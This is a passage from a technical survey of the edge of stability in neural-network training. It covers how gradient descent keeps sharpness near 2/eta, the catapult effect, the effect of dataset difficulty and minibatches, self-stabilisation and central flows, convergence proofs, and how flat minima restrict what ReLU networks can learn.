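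There is less evidence on adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step during training. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), reviewing earlier work in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, report that Adam also holds the sharpness near a characteristic value when run on the full dataset. Kamber and Parhi cite a 2026 result by Galli and colleagues in which GD with large adaptive steps was at the edge from the start of training. All the networks described here are small by current standards, partly because computing sharpness takes a lot of computation. Even for CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues estimated it from a tenth of the images.

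Yoo and colleagues also found an odd dependence on rounding error. In a very simple model, described below, GD at ordinary numerical precision went to the edge and converged, but at high precision the loss could blow up. They hypothesize that while the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, the oscillation along the sharpest direction shrinks exponentially until rounding error stops it. At higher precision, the oscillation would shrink much further and take longer to grow back, letting the sharpness climb well past $2/\eta$ in the meantime. In a small three-layer network, higher precision delayed the drop in sharpness but did not make the loss blow up.

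### Starting above the limit

Sharpness can also exceed $2/\eta$ at the first step. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) showed in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* that training often recovers. The loss shoots up for a few steps, the curvature drops, and GD then converges to a flatter minimum. They named this the catapult effect.

Their simplest model has one training example, with input 1 and label 0, and a linear network of width $m$ whose prediction is $f=u\cdot v/\sqrt m$. Let $\lambda=(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)/m$, which equals the sharpness at any exact fit. One GD step on the loss $f^2/2$ gives, with no approximation,

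$$f_{t+1}=\Big(1-\eta\lambda_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{m}\Big)f_t,\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{m}(\eta\lambda_t-4).$$

If $m$ is infinite, $\lambda$ never changes and $f$ diverges whenever $\eta\lambda>2$. At finite width, the second equation comes to the rescue. As $f$ grows, $f^2/m$ stops being negligible, and as long as $\eta\lambda<4$ the change in $\lambda$ is negative. With $m=100$, $\eta=1$, $f_0=1$ and $\lambda_0=3$, the limit is 2 and the run goes as follows:

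| Step | Prediction f | Loss | Curvature λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 2.0 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 7.5 | 2.95 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 24 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 41 | 2.20 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 5.8 | 0.71 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

The loss rises about eightyfold before it drops sharply, and $\lambda$ settles near 0.18, far below the limit. If $\eta\lambda_0$ is above 4, the curvature increases along with the error and the run diverges. Liang and Montúfar's formula in the previous section gives the same step-size threshold, $4/\lambda_0$, when the label is zero.

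Lewkowycz and colleagues then looked for the same thresholds in real networks trained by SGD with the squared loss, including a three-hidden-layer ReLU network on MNIST and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They measured the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel instead of the sharpness, which is close to it in wide networks. When the step size $\eta$ was below $2/\lambda_0$, the curvature hardly changed early in training. When it was above, the loss jumped and the curvature fell below $2/\eta$ within about ten steps. ReLU networks could be trained with larger steps than the model can, up to roughly $12/\lambda_0$.

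A catapult happens once, at the start of training, and can leave the sharpness well below the limit. Progressive sharpening may then raise it again. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the edge of stability as an endless series of very small catapults.

### More samples and harder samples

Until it reaches the edge, GD with a fixed step size usually follows the gradient flow closely, although Cohen and colleagues found exceptions among ReLU networks, deep linear networks and transformers. When GD does follow the flow, one can use the highest sharpness along the flow, $\lambda_{\text{peak}}$, to predict whether a run will reach the edge. If $\eta<2/\lambda_{\text{peak}}$, GD never reaches it.

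The size of the dataset has a strong effect on this peak. Cohen and colleagues trained one tanh network on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using gradient flow, and the sharpness rose further on the larger subsets. Yoo and colleagues saw the same with the squared loss and 1,000 to 10,000 images, and set out to explain it with a linear network that has a single neuron in each layer. With two layers, the model is

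$$f(x)=(x\cdot u)\,v ,$$

where $u$ is a vector and $v$ a number. To fit the data exactly, the product $uv$ has to solve the linear regression problem from the first section. The shortest solution is $X^\dagger y$, and its squared length is what Yoo and colleagues call the dataset difficulty:

$$Q=\|X^\dagger y\|^2=\sum_i \frac{d_i^2}{s_i^2}.$$

Here $s_i$ are the singular values of $X$, and $d_i$ is the component of the labels along the matching singular vector. A dataset is difficult if the labels vary along directions in which the inputs barely vary.

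Gradient flow preserves the difference between $\|u\|^2$ and $v^2$ (counting only the part of $u$ that affects the training predictions). If the two start equal, they stay equal, and an exact fit has $v^2=\sqrt Q$. A change in $u$ affects the predictions $v$ times as strongly as it would in linear regression, which multiplies the curvature by $v^2$. The final sharpness is therefore about $\frac{s_1^2}{n}\sqrt Q$, where $s_1^2/n$ is the sharpness of linear regression on the same inputs. For $D$ layers, the exponent of $Q$ is $(D-1)/D$ instead of ½.

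Yoo and colleagues computed these quantities for CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, averaged them over 50 random subsets, and compared them with the final sharpness of ordinary three-layer networks of width 512. They trained the networks by gradient flow until the loss was below $10^{-6}$, which is close to interpolation.

| Images | Difficulty Q | Predicted sharpness | Measured, linear network | Measured, tanh network |
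|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 283 | 495 | 248 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,111 | 1,471 | 510 |
| 1,000 | 44.4 | 9,876 | not measured | not measured |

The predicted change is in the right direction but too large for the tanh network. Across random subsets of the same size, the prediction correlated almost perfectly with the measured sharpness of linear networks, and between 0.73 and 0.95 with that of tanh networks on these images. Difficulty also varies a lot between tasks. For 1,000 pictures of the digits 3 and 5 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, $Q$ was 859.

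Nearly all of the effect comes from the rise in sharpness during training, not from its starting value. In the two-layer model with a standard random initialisation, the average sharpness at the start was about 265 for cats and dogs, whatever the number of images. In theory, the expected sharpness at the end of gradient flow is at least 514 for 100 images, 1,965 for 500 and 5,325 for 1,000. With $\eta=0.001$, the limit is 2,000, so a typical run on 500 images would just about stay below it, while a run on 1,000 images would reach it long before fitting the data.

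Label noise adds to the difficulty. It follows from the definition of $Q$ that independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises its expected value by $\sigma^2\sum_i 1/s_i^2$, and the smallest singular values dominate this sum.

GD may still be able to reach an exact fit after it reaches the edge. More data makes the exact fit found by gradient flow too sharp for GD, but flatter exact fits that compute the same function remain. In the two-layer model, one can make $v$ smaller and $u$ larger without changing any prediction. The bounds of Yoo and colleagues imply that for 1,000 images some exact fits have a sharpness below 60.

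Depth and width have less regular effects. The formula predicts that extra layers increase the sharpness if $Q>1$ and reduce it if $Q<1$. The tanh networks fit this prediction, as going from three layers to five lowered their final sharpness from 248 to 231 with 100 images and raised it from 510 to 624 with 300. Networks with the smooth SiLU activation did not, since their sharpness fell from 236 to 203 with 300 images. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks with the cross-entropy loss, but Yoo and colleagues found slightly more with the squared loss, where the sharpness rose from 510 at width 512 to 615 at width 2,048.

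### Minibatches

With SGD, the sharpness of the full loss usually levels off below $2/\eta$. When Cohen and colleagues varied the batch size, large batches behaved like full-batch GD, and smaller batches led to lower sharpness. In one run with batches of eight and the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness fell during most of training.

SGD still seems to have its own edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues paused a run with $\eta=0.01$ and batches of 32 at regular intervals and estimated how the next step would change the training loss on average. Sometimes the loss would rise and sometimes it would fall. With batches of 16 it would consistently have risen, and with batches of 64 it would consistently have fallen, so the run had moved to a region where its own batch size was near the boundary between the two.

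Andreyev and Beneventano identified a quantity that does settle at $2/\eta$. For a random batch $B$ with loss $L_B$ and Hessian $H_B$, they define

$$\text{Batch Sharpness}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\nabla L_B^\top H_B\nabla L_B\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla L_B\|^2\big]} .$$

Batch Sharpness is the curvature of the batch's own loss along the step SGD is about to take, averaged with longer steps weighted more. On a quadratic loss, a step lowers the loss on its own batch, on average, exactly when Batch Sharpness is below $2/\eta$. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Batch Sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and hovered there for every batch size, while the ordinary sharpness stopped rising at a lower value.

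The two-example model from the previous section, with curvatures 1 and 6, shows why there is a gap. The ordinary sharpness is the mean, 3.5. With batches of one, the steeper example also produces the larger gradients, so Batch Sharpness is $(1^3+6^3)/(1^2+6^2)\approx5.9$. If Batch Sharpness equals the limit, the ordinary sharpness is only about 60% of it.

Noise from the batches makes SGD oscillate even where the loss is very flat. To distinguish these oscillations from those caused by instability, Andreyev and Beneventano suddenly increased the step size or reduced the batch size during training. The change only made the oscillations larger if Batch Sharpness had not yet reached $2/\eta$, but set off a catapult if it had. This is good evidence that Batch Sharpness marks a real stability limit, but it does not determine how far below that limit the ordinary sharpness will stay. They left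 the mechanism open, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) claims to have found it.

Yoo and colleagues partly explain this for their two-layer model. Each SGD step tends to increase $\|u\|^2$ relative to $v^2$, by an amount that grows with $\eta^2$ and shrinks with the batch size. This moves training towards flatter exact fits, but they did not prove that SGD ends at a flatter fit than GD.

Other kinds of noise also lower the limit on sharpness. Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, studied a method that learns a probability distribution over the weights and draws $M$ random samples from it at each step. Their approximate formula for the limit is $\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1}{1+1/M}$, which is half the usual $2/\eta$ when $M=1$. Sharpness roughly followed this formula in a small network and stayed below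 $2/\eta$ in a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

### Runs that never reach the edge

A run can finish below the edge if the peak sharpness of the gradient flow is low. Cohen and colleagues list shallow networks, wide networks and small or easy datasets as cases where the sharpness may rise only a little and a step size that avoids the edge is practical. The extreme case is an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime, whose curvature does not change during training.

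Stopping early has the same effect, since the rise takes time. In some of Yoo and colleagues' runs on 1,000 images, the sharpness was still rising when training stopped. Other exceptions depend on the loss or the architecture. With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops late in training. With the squared loss and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations within a network, the sharpness can start very high, fall steeply and never recover.

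### Why does sharpness rise?

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why sharpness rises during training. The one-neuron model suggests that it rises because the weights in all layers have to grow to produce large enough outputs, and larger weights in one layer make the predictions more sensitive to changes in the others. Earlier work that Yoo and colleagues review reached a similar conclusion, using the size of the output layer's weights as a stand-in for sharpness. Another proposal they mention attributes the rise to outliers, groups of training examples that pull the network in opposite directions. None of these explanations yet predicts how far the sharpness of a realistic nonlinear network will rise.

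Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, takes a different route and asks why the curvature should end up at $2/\eta$ in particular. Let $d_k=\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k$ be the $k$-th step and $r_k$ a weighted average of the curvature along it. Taylor's theorem gives the exact change in the loss:

$$L(\theta_{k+1})-L(\theta_k)=-\frac{\|d_k\|^2}{2}\Big(\frac2\eta-r_k\Big).$$

The loss falls when $r_k$ is below $2/\eta$ and rises when it is above. Adding up the first $K$ steps, with $E_K=\sum_{k<K}\|d_k\|^2$, gives

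$$\frac{\sum_{k<K}\|d_k\|^2\,r_k}{E_K}=\frac2\eta-\frac{2\,\big(L(\theta_0)-L(\theta_K)\big)}{E_K}.$$

The left side is the average curvature along GD's path, with longer steps weighted more heavily. The loss can't fall below zero, so the last term is at most $2L(\theta_0)/E_K$. If GD keeps moving and $E_K$ grows without bound, the average curvature cannot stay below $2/\eta$. Litman ran GD at four step sizes for 4,000 steps each, and the average approached $2/\eta$ every time.

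The identity holds for any smooth loss, with no assumptions about the network, but the conclusion depends on $E_K$ becoming large. When the steps are small and the loss falls smoothly, $E_K$ is only about $\eta$ times the total fall in the loss. The right side is then close to zero, so the identity gives no useful information about the curvature. For the average to be within 1% of $2/\eta$, $E_K$ has to be a hundred times $\eta$ times the fall in the loss, and it gets that large only if GD oscillates for a long time. Litman's argument therefore explains why persistent oscillation goes with a curvature of $2/\eta$, but not why sharpness rises earlier, while GD is still following the gradient flow and hardly oscillating.

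## Why does a large step size push training toward flatter regions?

When the step size is too large for the local curvature, GD overshoots, and the overshooting also moves it sideways to places where the loss curves less. The two-parameter model shows this exactly. Its loss is $L(u,v)=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. With $r=uv-1$ for the prediction error, one GD step is

$$u_{t+1}=u_t-\eta r_t v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t-\eta r_t u_t .$$

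If we square both equations and subtract, the terms in $\eta r_t u_tv_t$ cancel, which leaves

$$u_{t+1}^2-v_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2r_t^2)\,(u_t^2-v_t^2).$$

The difference $u^2-v^2$, called the imbalance, determines which exact fits a run can converge to. On the curve $uv=1$ the sharpness is $u^2+v^2=\sqrt{(u^2-v^2)^2+4}$, so an imbalance closer to zero means a flatter minimum.

Gradient flow keeps the imbalance constant, as it does in the model of Yoo and colleagues, so it moves along a hyperbola. GD steps along the tangent to that hyperbola and lands on the side where the imbalance is smaller. The table shows two runs that start from $(3,0.5)$.

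| Step | Error r, η = 0.05 | Imbalance, η = 0.05 | Error r, η = 0.3 | Imbalance, η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 8.75 | 0.50 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 8.74 | −0.85 | 8.55 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 8.74 | 1.35 | 7.99 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 8.74 | −2.02 | 6.69 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 8.74 | 1.84 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 8.74 | −1.21 | 2.95 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 8.74 | −0.16 | 2.56 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 8.74 | −0.01 | 2.56 |

Gradient flow from this starting point would end at a minimum with sharpness 8.98. The run with $\eta=0.05$ ends close to that minimum, at sharpness 8.97. With $\eta=0.3$, the stability limit $2/\eta$ is 6.67, which is below 8.98, so GD cannot settle at that minimum. The error changes sign at each of the first five steps and grows to about 2, and these large errors remove most of the imbalance. GD then converges near $(1.70,0.59)$, where the sharpness is 3.25.

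Small steps have little effect on the imbalance. Each step reduces it by a fraction $\eta^2r^2$, and a run with small steps needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, so the total reduction is proportional to $\eta$ and vanishes in the limit of gradient flow. Larger steps reduce the imbalance more, but if $\eta|r|$ exceeds $\sqrt2$, the imbalance grows and the run may diverge.

Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, studied this model with vectors in place of $u$ and $v$. For step sizes up to about 2 divided by the initial sharpness, they proved that the error eventually shrinks exponentially and that GD ends with less imbalance than gradient flow, though some always remains. They also found that when steps are small, GD converges more slowly to flatter minima, because each step near a minimum with sharpness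 $s$ multiplies the error by about $1-\eta s$. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, had already proved that for step sizes up to roughly twice the usual limit, GD converges from almost every starting point to a minimum with $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2\le2/\eta$.

In the two-parameter model, the run with $\eta=0.3$ finished at less than half the stability limit, whereas the real networks in the previous section stayed close to theirs.

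### How oscillation reduces sharpness in general

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found a mechanism that doesn't depend on the form of the model. Suppose that GD has moved a distance $p$ from a reference point $\bar\theta$ along the sharpest direction, a unit vector $q$. Let $S$ be the sharpness at $\bar\theta$. The Taylor expansion of the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\bar\theta+pq)=\nabla L(\bar\theta)+pS\,q+\tfrac12p^2\,\nabla S+O(p^3).$$

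The second term makes GD jump back and forth along $q$, as it would on a parabola. The third term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which measure how the curvature changes with position. Since the curvature along $q$ is the sharpness, this term is a multiple of the sharpness gradient $\nabla S$.

At the edge of stability, $p$ changes sign at every step, so the second term nearly cancels over two steps. The third term depends on $p^2$, so it always has the same sign. A GD step subtracts this term, which amounts to a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness. Larger oscillations in $p$ therefore push training more strongly toward flatter regions.

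To turn this into a pair of equations, let $p_t$ be the swing at step $t$ and $e_t$ the excess sharpness, so that the sharpness is $2/\eta+e_t$. Two constants describe the loss near the reference point. The first, $\alpha=-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$, is the rate at which following the gradient raises the sharpness. The second is $\beta=\|\nabla S\|^2$. To leading order,

$$p_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta e_t)\,p_t,\qquad e_{t+1}\approx e_t+\eta\Big(\alpha-\frac{\beta p_t^2}{2}\Big).$$

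These equations produce a cycle with four stages:

1. While the swing is small, the sharpness rises by about $\eta\alpha$ per step. This is progressive sharpening.
2. Once the sharpness passes $2/\eta$, the excess $e_t$ is positive and the swing grows exponentially.
3. When the size of the swing exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the push against sharpness outweighs progressive sharpening, and the sharpness starts to fall.
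4. The swing is still large when the sharpness drops below $2/\eta$, so the sharpness keeps falling for a while. The swing now shrinks, until progressive sharpening takes over again.

The continuous version has the same form as the equations for predator and prey populations, and its conserved quantity can be used to calculate how far the sharpness overshoots. If the swing is a tenth of $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$ when the sharpness crosses the limit, the excess peaks at about $1.9\sqrt\alpha$. If the swing is a thousandth of $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the peak is about $3.6\sqrt\alpha$, because a smaller swing takes longer to grow large enough to lower the sharpness. This fits the explanation that Yoo and colleagues proposed for the effect of numerical precision.

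The simplified equations also have a resting point, with a constant swing of $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$ and no excess sharpness. In the continuous version, a run that starts elsewhere would circle this point forever. In Damian and colleagues' experiments, however, the cycles died down after a few rounds and the swing approached the predicted value.

While the sharpness stays near its limit, GD can still make progress in other directions. Damian and colleagues show that it approximately follows projected gradient descent, which minimises the loss subject to $S(\theta)\le2/\eta$ by moving back to the nearest allowed point after each gradient step. They compared the two methods on three-layer fully connected and convolutional networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a two-layer transformer trained on film reviews. GD stayed close to the constrained path throughout, while its distance from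 gradient flow kept growing.

Damian and colleagues' theorem proves less than their experiments suggest. It assumes that progressive sharpening continues along the constrained path, that only one eigenvalue is near $2/\eta$, and that the third and fourth derivatives of the loss are well behaved. Under these assumptions, the predictions hold for a number of steps of order $1/(\eta\sqrt\alpha)$, about the length of one cycle, which isn't enough to prove that GD converges. They checked the assumptions numerically, and some experiments, especially those with the logistic loss, violated the bound on the fourth derivatives and needed a more general version of the equations.

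### Averaging out the oscillations

Several eigenvalues usually reach the edge during training, and the swings then affect one another and can become chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes only the average path, which avoids having to follow every swing.

With one eigenvalue at the edge, the average swing is zero but the average squared swing, $\sigma^2$, is not. Averaging the Taylor expansion above removes its second term and gives the central flow,

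$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(\theta)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(\theta)\Big].$$

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. Nobody has to choose the strength of the penalty, because only one value keeps the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\|\nabla S\|^2}=\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The quantity $\sigma^2$ is the square of the swing at the resting point of the previous equations. If following the gradient would lower the sharpness, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the flow leaves the edge. When several eigenvalues are at the edge, a matrix $\Sigma$ replaces $\sigma^2$ and describes the size of the swings in each direction and how they are correlated. This matrix must be a valid covariance matrix, contain swings only in directions whose curvature is $2/\eta$, and stop those curvatures from rising. Cohen and colleagues show that exactly one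 matrix meets these conditions.

The step size sets both the speed of the central flow, as it does for gradient flow, and the boundary $S=2/\eta$ that the path cannot cross. A larger $\eta$ therefore means faster movement within a smaller region. The loss along the central flow never rises. GD's recorded loss is higher by about $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/\eta$ on average, because GD bounces between the walls of a valley while the central flow runs along the floor. Training can therefore make steady progress even though the recorded loss often goes up.

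The derivation is informal, so the case for the central flow rests mainly on experiments. In one, Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with the squared loss and $\eta=0.01$. The largest eigenvalue reached 200 after about 2,900 steps, and the second-largest did so after about 3,600. The central flow stayed close to GD through both events, while gradient flow drifted away. Later, when three eigenvalues were at the edge, $\Sigma$ correctly predicted the average squared swing in each direction, although the individual swings looked erratic.

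Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the sequence model Mamba, with both the squared loss and cross-entropy. The central flow generally predicted the weights, the network's outputs and the smoothed loss curve well. It became less accurate in several situations:

- At larger step sizes, errors accumulated faster. At very large ones, GD sometimes diverged in the middle of training, which the central flow never does.
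- Networks with ReLU activations or max pooling often followed it poorly, because their losses are not smooth.
- Large spikes during training could throw GD off the predicted path. This was more common with cross-entropy than with the squared loss.

The method also doesn't yet cover minibatches or momentum, and it is too expensive to compute for large networks.

The central flow also leaves out the overshoot in sharpness. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the swing its own differential equation, so the swing lags behind the sharpness. This reproduces the overshoot and the damped cycles that follow. On a convolutional network trained with the squared loss, both flows matched GD well. Once several eigenvalues had reached the edge, the sharpness under GD settled somewhat above $2/\eta$. Edge Flow reproduced part of this gap, whereas the central flow holds the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$.

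*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives a setting in which the central flow is the exact limit of GD. It keeps $\eta$ fixed, because GD never reaches the edge in the usual limit of tiny steps, and writes the loss as $g+\varepsilon h$, where $g$ is a steep valley with a level floor and $\varepsilon h$ adds a gentle slope along it. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, three timescales separate. GD jumps across the valley at every step, the cycles of sharpness take on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps, and movement along the floor takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that is about 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The cycles also become smaller as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, leaving the central flow in the limit.

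Berthier describes the result as a conjecture with strong supporting evidence, because the method matches terms of the same size without bounding the error. The derivation also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, which can fail. For example, on the loss $\tfrac12yx^2-\varepsilon y$, a run that starts at $x=0$ never oscillates. Without oscillation to reduce it, the sharpness, which equals $y$, rises without limit. Real networks are unlikely to start with no oscillation, but the example shows that the mechanism depends on it.

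### When the averaged path stops short of an exact fit

The loss along the central flow never rises, but it may not reach zero. On the boundary $S=2/\eta$, the flow stops if the only way to reduce the loss further is to increase the sharpness. The loss gradient and $\sigma^2$ are both nonzero at such a point, so GD keeps oscillating around it.

The two-parameter model does this when $\eta=1.1$. Its flattest exact fit has sharpness 2, above the limit of 1.82. When training starts at $(0.5,0.5)$, the two parameters remain equal, and the sharpness near the minimum is $3u^2-1$. The central flow therefore stops at $u=v=0.969$, where the sharpness reaches the limit and the model's output is 0.94 instead of 1. The central flow also predicts a typical swing of 0.142 in each parameter.

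GD ends up alternating between $u=v=1.116$ and $u=v=0.815$. The midpoint is 0.965 and the swing to either side is 0.151, both close to the prediction. The model's output keeps jumping between about 1.25 and 0.66, crossing an exact fit each time without settling on it, so the loss never falls below 0.03.

### What has been proved about convergence

In *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025) proved how fast GD converges in settings like this one, including cases where the loss never starts to fall steadily. They consider a model with one numerical output and one training example. The parameter settings that fit this example exactly then form a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the parameter space, and every point near the surface can be described by its position along the surface and its distance from it.

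In suitable coordinates, the distance $z$ changes approximately as

$$z\;\to\;(1-\eta\lambda)\,z+z^3,$$

where $\lambda$ is the sharpness at the nearest exact fit. When $\eta\lambda$ is slightly above 2, the first term makes $z$ flip sign and grow, and the cubic term limits the growth. Meanwhile, the position along the surface follows Riemannian gradient descent on the sharpness. This means that GD slides along the surface of exact fits in the direction in which sharpness falls fastest, by an amount proportional to $z^2$. It is the same push that Damian and colleagues found, here with the exact fits as the reference points.

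The long-run behavior of gradient descent depends on how $\eta$ compares with $2/\lambda_*$, where $\lambda_*$ is the sharpness of the flattest exact fit. In the two-parameter model, $\lambda_*=2$, so the threshold is $\eta=1$.

| Regime | Two-parameter model | Where GD ends when it starts near the flattest fit |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | η below 1 | At an exact fit that is generally not the flattest, after a possible period of instability; the error then shrinks exponentially |
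| Critical | η equal to 1 | At the flattest fit, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t |
| Supercritical | η slightly above 1 | In a cycle of two points around the flattest fit, which it approaches exponentially fast |

The run with $\eta=0.3$ at the start of this section behaved as in the subcritical regime. GD slides along the surface only while it is swinging, so the sliding dies out once GD is stable, usually before it reaches the flattest fit. In the critical regime, the swings last long enough for GD to reach that fit, but convergence is very slow. With $\eta=1$ and equal starting parameters close to 1, the prediction error after $t$ steps is about $1/(2\sqrt t)$, or 0.005 after 10,000 steps.

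These theorems also assume that the model is smooth near the exact fits, a condition that ReLU networks can violate. The sharpness must have a bowl-shaped minimum along the surface, and GD must stay on the straight line that passes through the flattest fit at right angles to the surface if it starts there. MacDonald and colleagues showed that products of any number of scalar parameters meet these conditions. The restriction to one training example is severe for a question about sample size.

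*Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) removes that restriction, allowing any number of training examples and a whole surface of flattest fits instead of a single point. With $q$ numbers to fit, $q$ directions lead away from the exact fits. GD oscillates along the sharpest of these and contracts exponentially along the others, so the same three regimes appear. MacDonald and Vidal also repair a flawed proof in the 2025 paper.

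The main application is deep matrix factorisation, in which GD trains several weight matrices so that their product matches a target matrix. The theorems apply if the hidden layers are wide enough and the target has full rank and a single largest singular value. The earlier theory assumed an isolated flattest fit, so it did not cover this problem, where the flattest fits form a smooth surface.

This is still far from a deep network in training. The product of the matrices is linear, and GD must start close to a flattest fit. The theory also requires one eigenvalue to be clearly larger than the rest, whereas several were at the edge of stability in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues. MacDonald and Vidal do not think their results explain progressive sharpening or the edge of stability, except at the very end of training.

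Neither theory explains why networks often finish training with sharpness just below $2/\eta$. Gan proves that this happens for losses of the form $l(uv)$ when $l$ satisfies product-stability, the condition given earlier for stable two-point cycles. GD first settles close to such a cycle. Each step then multiplies the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ by $1-\eta^2\,l'(uv)^2$, just as in the squared-loss model, so the imbalance shrinks and the sharpness falls with it. As the sharpness falls, the two points of the cycle move closer together until they meet at sharpness $2/\eta$, and GD then converges.

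The final sharpness is approximately

$$\frac2\eta-\frac{3\,(l'')^4}{3(l''')^2-l''\,l''''}\,\eta ,$$

with the derivatives taken at the minimum. For $(u^2v^2-1)^2$, the function that Zhu and colleagues analysed, this equals $2/\eta-8\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$, GD finishes at about 199.92, only just below the limit of 200. For the plain squared loss $(uv-1)^2$, the denominator is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. No narrow cycle catches the swings in that case, so they grow until they have removed much of the imbalance, and GD can end far below the limit.

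Gan's theorem is also local. GD has to start close to a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above $2/\eta$, and $\eta$ has to be small. The proof covers two parameters, or one neuron in each of two linear layers. To see whether product-stability might hold more widely, Gan trained a tanh network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes and measured a many-parameter version of the condition. It was large and positive while the sharpness oscillated around $2/\eta$, as one would expect from the theory. Gan leaves open whether and how complex networks satisfy such conditions.

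## What kind of function does a flat minimum represent?

Exact fits of the two-parameter model all compute the same function, whatever their sharpness. In a ReLU network, they can compute different functions, and some of those functions have no flat implementation at all, so the limit on sharpness also restricts which functions GD can learn. The simplest case is a two-layer network with one input and $k$ neurons:

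$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i\max(w_ix+b_i,0)+c .$$

### Knots and slope changes

Each neuron's output is zero on one side of the point $\tau_i=-b_i/w_i$ and linear on the other. Their sum is therefore a piecewise linear function with a knot at each $\tau_i$, where the slope changes by $v_i|w_i|$. The second derivative $f''$ is zero except at the knots, where it has infinitely narrow spikes. The area of each spike is the slope change at that knot, so $\int|f''(x)|\,dx$ is the sum of the sizes of all the slope changes.

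A tent that rises with slope 2 and falls with slope −2 has a total absolute change in slope of 4. A curve that makes the same turn in ten small steps also has a total of 4, but a zigzag with ten corners as sharp as the tent's has a total of 40.

Doubling $w_i$ and $b_i$ and halving $v_i$ leaves $f$ the same but changes the sharpness. To tell whether GD can reach a function, we therefore need the sharpness of the function's flattest implementation. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) gives a lower bound on this sharpness.

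### From sharpness to slope changes

At an interpolating solution, the Hessian is the average of $\nabla_\theta f(x_j)\nabla_\theta f(x_j)^\top$, so the curvature along a unit direction $q$ is the average of $(q\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j))^2$. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so if $q$ points along the average gradient, the curvature is at least the squared length of that average gradient. The sharpness is at least this large too, because it is the largest curvature in any direction.

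The average gradient is easy to write down. For neuron $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of training inputs on which it is active, $m_i$ the mean of those inputs, and $d_i$ their mean distance from the knot. The average derivatives of the prediction are:

| Parameter | Average derivative |
|---|---|
| Input weight $w_i$ | $v_i\,p_i\,m_i$ |
| Bias $b_i$ | $v_i\,p_i$ |
| Output weight $v_i$ | $\lvert w_i\rvert\,p_i\,d_i$ |
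| Output bias $c$ | 1 |

Adding up the squares gives

$$\lambda_{\max}(H)\;\ge\;1+\sum_i p_i^2\Big[v_i^2(1+m_i^2)+w_i^2d_i^2\Big]\;\ge\;1+2\sum_i|v_iw_i|\;p_i^2\,d_i\sqrt{1+m_i^2}.$$

The second inequality is $\alpha^2+\beta^2\ge2\alpha\beta$. It removes the dependence on the implementation because rescaling a neuron changes the two squares but not the product $|v_iw_i|$, which is the size of the slope change.

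Suppose a single neuron computes $\max(x,0)$ and many inputs are spread evenly over $[-1,1]$. Then $p$, $m$ and $d$ are all ½, and the first lower bound is $1+0.3125v^2+0.0625w^2$. This bound is 1.375 when $w=v=1$ and 7.25 when $w=10$ and $v=0.1$, although the function is the same. Its lowest value for any pair with $wv=1$ is 1.28, at about $w=1.50$ and $v=0.67$, which equals the second lower bound.

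The factor $p_i^2d_i\sqrt{1+m_i^2}$ depends only on where the knot is and on which side of it the neuron is active. Let $X$ be a training input drawn at random. For a neuron that is active to the right of a knot at $x$, the factor is

$$g^+(x)=P(X>x)^2\;\mathbb E[X-x\mid X>x]\;\sqrt{1+\mathbb E[X\mid X>x]^2},$$

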